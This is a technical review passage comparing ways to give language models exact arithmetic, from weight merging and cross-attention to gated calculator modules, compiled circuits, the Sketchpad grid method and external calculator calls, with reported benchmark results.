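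The base is the language model that both other models were built from. If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in the vision model and 0.40 in the mathematics model, then with λ = 0.9 the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.58. The base cancels out, so the merged weight is 90% of the vision model's weight plus 10% of the mathematics model's, and no further training is necessary.

Their main example merged LLaVA, an open vision-language model with eight billion weights, with Dart-Math, a mathematics model of the same size. Accuracy changed as follows:

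| Test questions | LLaVA | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematics | 25.4% | 28.9% |
| MathVista, general | 51.7% | 48.7% |
| MathVerse, mostly in text | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| MathVerse, entirely in the picture | 16.0% | 17.4% |
| MMStar, mathematics | 30.0% | 33.6% |

The merged model improved most on questions written mostly as text and improved little when the whole question was in a picture. It lost 3 points on general questions about images. The researchers chose λ using MathVista, so the gain on that test may be slightly inflated, but the model also improved on mathematics tests they had not used to choose λ.

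Other pairs gained less. Idefics2, another model with eight billion weights, got no overall benefit from most of the mathematics models, and merging it with one of them, MetaMath, lowered its score on the MathVision test from 17.1% to 11.8%. Chen and colleagues think Idefics2 had already learned much of what the mathematics models could add. Most scores for InternVL2, which has 76 billion weights, rose by about a point.

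These gains don't show that merging transfers a calculator. The tests include geometry, algebra and charts, and a model can improve on them without getting better at sums. LLaVA's language model also started as Llama-3-8B, so it presumably had Llama's addition neurons before the merge.

Another possible explanation is that the mathematics model mainly contributed a tendency to write out the steps. The merged model's answers became much longer on geometry and algebra questions, and its performance improved most on the kinds of questions where its answers lengthened most.

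To find where the different abilities are, Chen and colleagues replaced LLaVA's layers one at a time with those of the original Llama. Replacing early layers reduced accuracy on general questions about images the most. Accuracy on mathematical questions rose, which suggests that learning about images had overwritten some of the model's ability to reason. When they replaced the merged model's layers with LLaVA's, accuracy on mathematical questions fell from about the fifth layer onwards. This result is compatible with Llama's arithmetic taking place in the second half of its 32 layers, but it is far too coarse to identify particular neurons.

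### Why a shared ancestor matters

Averaging the weights of two networks makes sense only if weights in the same position do the same job in both. Suppose the first neuron in one network responds to even sums and the second to sums above 150, while another network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both networks give the same answers, but averaging their weights turns each neuron into a mix of the two detectors, so neither neuron works properly.

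Nothing makes separate training runs put the thousands of neurons in an MLP in the same order. Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor don't have this problem because they start with every neuron in the same position. A short period of fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a neuron usually keeps roughly the same function and the layers can still use one another's outputs.

*Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on the same property, but exchanges whole layers instead of averaging all of them. The method starts with two fine-tuned versions of one model, one trained on a target language and the other on mathematics in English. The combined model takes its first and last layers from the language version and its middle layers from the mathematics version. The outer layers are meant to translate between the target language and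 a representation that the middle layers can use for mathematics.

The researchers added a few averaged layers at each boundary so that a layer from one version would not feed directly into a layer from the other. These buffers gave no statistically significant benefit over simply using the mathematics version's layers. The researchers note that they had fine-tuned both versions only briefly, so their internal codes had probably not diverged much. After longer training, the buffers might matter more, or the swap might fail.

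A network trained only on arithmetic has none of these advantages. The one-layer network for addition modulo 113 is so small that most of Llama's weights have no counterpart in it to average with. Even two networks trained on that same task can learn different frequencies. An engineer could instead place an adder beside Llama's layers, but would still need a converter between Llama's representation of whole numbers and the adder's separate digits.

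## Connecting a separate calculator module to a larger model

To avoid overwriting the calculator or the larger model, engineers can leave both unchanged and train only an interface between them. The interface must determine when to call the calculator, extract the operands and the operation, and return the result in a form the larger model can use.

Suppose someone tells a language model that she had 226 stamps and gave away 68, and asks how many are left. The interface between the model and the calculator has to turn the model's internal state into 226, 68 and a minus sign. If it passes 86 instead of 68, the answer will be wrong even if the calculator is perfect. The interface should not call the calculator if the same numbers appear as page numbers. When the calculator produces 158, the interface has to give the model either the token for 158 or a vector that its later layers treat as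 158.

### Two frozen models joined by attention

Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM AUGMENTED LLMs*, joined a small language model to a larger one while keeping the weights of both fixed. Both models read the same text. At regular intervals in the layers, a trained matrix converts the small model's states to the size the large model uses, and a trained attention layer lets the large model read them:

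new state = large model's state + attention(query from the large model, keys and values from the small model)

This is cross-attention, which reads from another network instead of from other positions in the same one.

In their arithmetic test, the small model had memorized 25,000 pairs, each a short string (the key) and a random whole number. The large model could do arithmetic but had never seen the pairs. The task was to evaluate expressions with three to six keys, such as K1 + K2 − K3. The researchers trained the connection on examples that used only 20% of the keys. They report these accuracies, the last row being for arithmetic on held-out keys:

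| Task | Small model | Large model | Joined models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing keys with their numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Arithmetic on numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic on keys | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The connection must carry information from the small model, because most of the numbers were stored only there. It may also have learned some arithmetic or the format of the answers. The joined models did better on keys than on the same kinds of expressions written with numbers, which is odd if the large model simply receives the numbers and calculates as before. The paper leaves this unclear, because it describes the training examples as arithmetic on keys in one passage and as only replacing keys with numbers in another.

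A gain after joining two models also doesn't show that the small one is responsible. On a programming test, the large model solved 16.4% of the problems alone and 22.5% when joined to a small model trained on code. When Bansal and colleagues joined it to an untrained small model, it still solved 20.1%, so more than half of the gain came from the weights added and trained to connect the models.

The experiment combines two skills, with the small model acting as the lookup table and the large model as the calculator. Reversing the roles would be harder. Cross-attention returns results to the large model well, but in this version information flows only in that direction. A small calculator would therefore have to find the operands in the text without access to the large model's representation of it. A network trained only on sums such as "226 − 68 =" can't do that with a story about stamps.

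### A programmed calculator inside Llama

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, built an interface that does extract the operands. Their Integrated Gated Calculator sits after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose own weights stay fixed. The arithmetic is ordinary code that runs on the same processor as the network, and training affects only the 17 million weights of the interface. For a question such as "What is 324 times 87332?", it works in four steps:

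1. It waits for the token that marks the end of the user's message, because the question may be incomplete until then.
2. An attention step reads the earlier tokens. For each place in both operands, the module assigns a probability to every possible digit, and it does the same for the four operations.
3. It picks the most probable digits and operation and calculates the result, 28295568.
4. It converts the digits of the result into changes to the states of later tokens. A trained gate for each token controls the size of the change and can reduce it almost to zero when the text needs no arithmetic.

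The way Llama divides numbers into tokens strongly affected the results. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The fourth digit from the left is always at the start of the second token, but the position of the units digit depends on the length of the number. Training worked when the researchers lined up the operands by their first digits, but it often failed to improve on ordinary fine-tuning when they lined them up by their units, as people do on paper.

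Training normally works backwards from an error in the answer to calculate a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to reduce the error. The gradient can't pass through step 3, because a tiny change in a digit's probability usually doesn't change which digit is chosen. Dietz and Klakow therefore labelled every training question with the right operands and operation, and trained the input side on those labels. They trained the output side on correct results from the start, so it didn't have to wait for the input side to improve.

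They tested the system on the arithmetic questions in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, which use numbers of up to five digits. They compared it with a Llama that had the same number of new weights but no calculator, and with PaLM, a much larger Google model that saw solved examples instead of being fine-tuned:

| Operation | Llama with calculator | Llama, fine-tuned only | PaLM, 535 billion weights |
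|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Subtraction | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| Multiplication | 99% | 22% | 91% |
| Division | 98% | 75% | 97% |

The calculator is exact on numbers of this size, so the remaining 1–2% of errors must come from reading the question or writing the answer. Dietz and Klakow attribute the slightly lower score on division to a difference between the numbers in their training and test questions. This suggests that the interface, unlike the calculator, depends on familiar examples.

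They also tried adding a path from the input side to the output side that bypassed the calculator. Accuracy then varied more and ended lower. They think the network learned rough answers through the bypass before the calculator became useful. Somani ran into the same problem when a retrained network ignored its new attention heads.

Deciding when to calculate was easy in these tests because each question contained one calculation in a simple, recognizable form, and the module always ran at the end of the message. Dietz and Klakow didn't test word problems. The module also handles numbers only up to a fixed length, ten digits in their version, though they point out that 99% of the numbers in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, have four digits or fewer.

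OccamLLM (Dugan et al., 2024), presented as a way to do exact arithmetic in a single step, also relies on programmed arithmetic. Such systems are evidence that a network can learn to operate a calculator, but not that a learned calculator works well as a module.

### An arithmetic layer that lets gradients through

The neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, avoids the blocked gradient by never choosing a digit. Trask and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a layer that works directly on quantities. Its adding part multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results:

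output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each w = tanh(u) × sigmoid(v)

Training adjusts u and v. The first factor lies between −1 and 1, and the second between 0 and 1. Their product tends to settle near −1, 0 or 1, so the layer learns to subtract an input, ignore it or add it. A second part does the same with the logarithms of the inputs, which turns addition into multiplication.

In one of the tests, such a layer sat on top of a network that reads pictures of handwritten digits and counted the digits. Unlike with the gated calculator, an error in the final count can also train the picture-reading network without anyone labelling the operands, because every step is smooth.

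The disadvantage is that the arithmetic is only approximate. If a weight settles at 0.999 instead of 1, an input of 500,000 contributes 499,500. The error may not matter when the layer counts a few objects, because rounding gives the right number, but it would make the last digits of a long sum wrong.

### Learned operators chained through text

In *Executing Arithmetic*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2024) used learned weights for the arithmetic and text as the interface. Their Composable Arithmetic Execution Framework adds two small sets of weights (LoRA adapters) to Llama 3.1 8B for each operation. One, the aligner, rewrites a problem in a special notation and converts the result back. The other, the executor, does the calculation one written step at a time.

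For 45 + 67, the aligner reverses the digits and marks the column to start from. The executor then writes 2 and carries 1, moves both markers one column along, writes 1 and carries 1 again, and writes the final 1, which gives 112. Each step produces text containing both numbers, the digits written so far, the carry and the next command, and this text is the only input to the next step.

Executors can also call one another. To subtract 12345 from 47819, the subtraction executor has the model do the following:

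99999 − 12345 = 87654

47819 + 87654 = 135473

135473 + 1 = 135474, which becomes 35474 without its first digit

No column in the first line needs a borrow, so the existing addition executor performs the harder step. To multiply, another executor repeatedly calls the addition and "less than" executors, adding one factor to a running total until a counter reaches the other factor.

The framework got 98.6% of sums of two 100-digit numbers right, compared with 43.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. As with the gated calculator, the interface caused more errors than the arithmetic. The executor was usually more reliable than the aligner, although it had to take many more steps. In five-digit subtraction, for example, the executor made no errors, but the aligner set up only 98.8% of the problems correctly.

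The 99.3% for multiplication applies only to problems where one factor was between 1 and 15. With repeated addition, multiplying by 9,999 would take 9,999 rounds, each with several additions and comparisons. Lai and colleagues say even calculations with hundreds of steps are very slow. The model also tends to drop or add digits in repeated patterns such as 999, so it may fail on some of the hardest carry problems.

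### Programs compiled into a model's weights

An engineer who knows the procedure can also calculate the weights that carry it out, without training. The earlier systems RASP and Tracr translate programs into the weights of small, purpose-built transformers. CoNNs (2024) and Tracr-Injection (2025) added compiled programs to already trained language models, but still used training to integrate them. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) mentions projects that put a simple processor and a file system into Alibaba's Qwen models.

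In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Each state in these models is a list of 2,560 numbers. Sah made the list longer and reserved the new positions for the circuits, so they don't have to share space with the model's own information.

The main difficulty is that these models rescale the state before each part of a layer. A 7 that the circuit stores could arrive as 0.7 or 0.07, depending on what else the state contains. Sah's solution is to store a fixed reference value r alongside each number x. Rescaling multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

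(λ × x) / (λ × r) = x / r

A weighted sum of a few dozen neurons, each set to a different scale, can very closely approximate division, which neurons can't do directly. With only one scale, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

The circuits handle numbers of up to six digits and do not compute larger products. On 1,200 problems, the digits they wrote were right 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. The whole number in the model's answer was right in 97.08% and 99.50% of cases, compared with 15.67% and 47.33% for the unmodified models. Most of the circuit's errors come from rounding, and Granite's circuit reached 100% when Sah ran it at higher numerical precision. Compressing the circuit's weights to eight or four bits each, a common way to save memory, made it fail.

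One of Sah's experiments shows how much the form of the result matters. Granite normally writes up to three digits as one token, but an early version of the circuit wrote one digit per token. On 60 grade-school word problems, the model's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 36.7%, although the circuit's arithmetic was correct in 18 of the 19 problems that went wrong. Granite misread the single-digit tokens, for example by treating them as decimals. The loss of accuracy disappeared when the circuit wrote ordinary three-digit tokens.

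In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent, a Claude Code session, designed circuits and added them to small Qwen and Gemma models as extra attention heads and neurons. In one addition circuit, a head first checks that the word "Reply" is at the expected place in the prompt. Other heads then measure the length of the operands and fetch the matching digits, and later layers work out the carry and write each digit of the sum. Gates keep the circuit's output at exactly zero unless the prompt follows the expected template.

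The agent could run the models only on additions of up to 12 digits and multiplications of up to 6 digits. None of the ten addition circuits made an error on 3,000 test sums of up to 30 digits, and the finished multiplication circuits averaged 100% accuracy on factors of up to 20 digits. Rivadeneira Quintero had set the tests and the criteria for success before the sessions began.

But the agents reported that the addition circuits can fail when each of five to eight consecutive columns sums to 9. Random sums of up to 30 digits contain a run of even five such columns only about once in 10,000 cases, so the test was unlikely to find the fault, and its perfect score was less useful than knowing the design.

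These circuits depend on narrow triggers. Sah's circuits never activated on 11,134 texts that shouldn't trigger them, but they don't activate on unspaced expressions such as "888+-25=" either. Rivadeneira Quintero's circuits respond only to their template. Both papers are single-author preprints from November 2026, and so far the circuits come from known procedures. *LM2* is closer to what a learned calculator would need, because it compiles a trained component into added layers of another model, but a separate program still controls when the component is used and decodes its output.

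### Exactness from a finite table

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) limits what the network can see to get around the "quus" problem, which is that no finite test can prove a network correct for problems of every length. The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small vision-language model, with a LoRA adapter trained on arithmetic. Ordinary software draws the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time as a 32 × 96 pixel image. In one forward pass, the model outputs a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. The software writes these down and moves to the next cells.

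For addition, the three cells hold two digits and a carry. Each digit can also be blank, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible pictures. The procedures for all the operations, including long division and square roots, need 2,446 pictures. Mohsenvand tested every one on the laptop that runs the model and found no errors. Each step depends only on the current picture, so even a 1,000-digit sum contains only pictures that were tested. This isn't true of the framework of Lai and colleagues, where each step reads both complete numbers and the number of possible inputs is therefore unlimited.

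Rounding could still change a result, so Mohsenvand measured the gap between the correct token's logit and the next-highest logit. The smallest gap was 3.02. If each logit changes by less than 1.51, the correct token keeps the highest logit, even if its own logit falls and the other rises. The changes measured when the model processed several pictures at once were below this limit.

The system got all 220 long sums and products right. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the ten other models tested, got 217 right.

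The network learned a table here, while conventional code supplies the procedure. Without the adapter, the model got only 12 of the 2,446 pictures right, so the table is the product of training. The guarantee holds only if the surrounding code is correct and the problem reaches the grid without a mistake. The picture test also doesn't show whether the system can read photographs or handwriting, because the software draws all the digits in a fixed style.

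A single number, g, switches the adapter on and off:

layer output = original output + g × adapter's output

Setting g = 0 restores the original model exactly. This switch is useful because an earlier adapter without one lowered the model's score on following instructions by 16.4 points. Mohsenvand also trained a version that turns the grid on automatically when needed during a conversation. This automatic switching lowered the score on new grade-school word problems by 5.8 points, even though the arithmetic was exact.

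### Compared with an ordinary calculator call

The simplest alternative is to do the arithmetic in software outside the network. Sah tested a program that recognizes an expression in the text and passes it to Python. This method solved every problem and left the model unchanged.

| Method | Exactness | What needs training | Images and speech | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 84.3% on keys | The connection | Earlier work used it for images; arithmetic untested | Hard, because the models exchange vectors |
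| Gated calculator | Exact arithmetic, 98–99% overall | The interface, with labelled operands | Untested | Read the chosen operands and operation |
| NALU | Approximate | The layer and the network that feeds it | Counting digits in pictures | See whether weights are near −1, 0 or 1 |
| Chained operators | 98.6% on 100-digit sums | Two adapters per operation | Text only | Read each written step |
| Compiled circuits | 97–100% in the main tests | Nothing | Fixed text patterns only | Analyse the known design and rounding |
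| Sketchpad | Exact at any length if the surrounding code is right | One adapter | Only digits drawn by its own software | Test all 2,446 pictures |
| Calculator call | Exact once the expression is right | Little or nothing | Anything the model can turn into text | Read the expression and result |

None of these methods helps when the model sets up the wrong calculation, as the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often did. Rivadeneira Quintero estimated how much perfect arithmetic could help Qwen2.5-1.5B on 400 problems from GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers. With written reasoning, the model got 23.5% right. Perfect addition and subtraction would raise this to 28.25%, and perfect arithmetic in all four operations would raise it to 32%. In Sah's larger models, accuracy on ordinary grade-school problems rose by no more than one percentage point.

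Dietz and Klakow give speed as one reason to put the calculator inside the model, since a call to outside software makes the model write extra tokens and moves data between processors. But they report no timings, and an internal module also takes time to run. Even a compact version of Sah's circuits increased the time Granite took to process a 512-token prompt from 34 to 53 milliseconds. On a laptop, Sketchpad took a median of 2 seconds for sums and differences of up to 20 digits. An internal module would save far more time if it replaced the thousands of tokens of written reasoning reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, but a calculator call also avoids most of those tokens.

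They also argue that an internal calculator could be present from the start of training, so that the language model learns to represent operands in a form the calculator can read, instead of learning to guess answers and later having to unlearn the habit. The idea is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that it works with their module. Because the module blocks the gradient, some of the training text would also need labelled operands. NALU doesn't need these labels, but it isn't exact. Engineers can also use labelled examples to train a model to make calculator calls, so the need for labels doesn't favour either calculator calls or the internal module.

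The remaining argument for an internal module is that the model does not have to write the calculation out as text and read the result back. It could use the result in the same forward pass without interrupting its answer. This might help with nested calculations, though the gated calculator handles only one calculation per question. However, when the expression is written out, a person can see that the model wrote 226 − 86 instead of 226 − 68. Such an error is harder to notice with an internal module unless the module displays its operands, as the gated calculator can.

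Text also lets the same calculator work with different modalities. Whether the stamp problem is spoken or shown in a picture, the model can write the same "226 − 68". An internal interface would have to find the operands in the internal states produced by each modality. The gated calculator reads them after layer 1, but Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens come to resemble text tokens only in later layers. An interface trained on typed numbers would therefore probably fail on numbers in pictures until engineers retrained it or moved it to a later layer.
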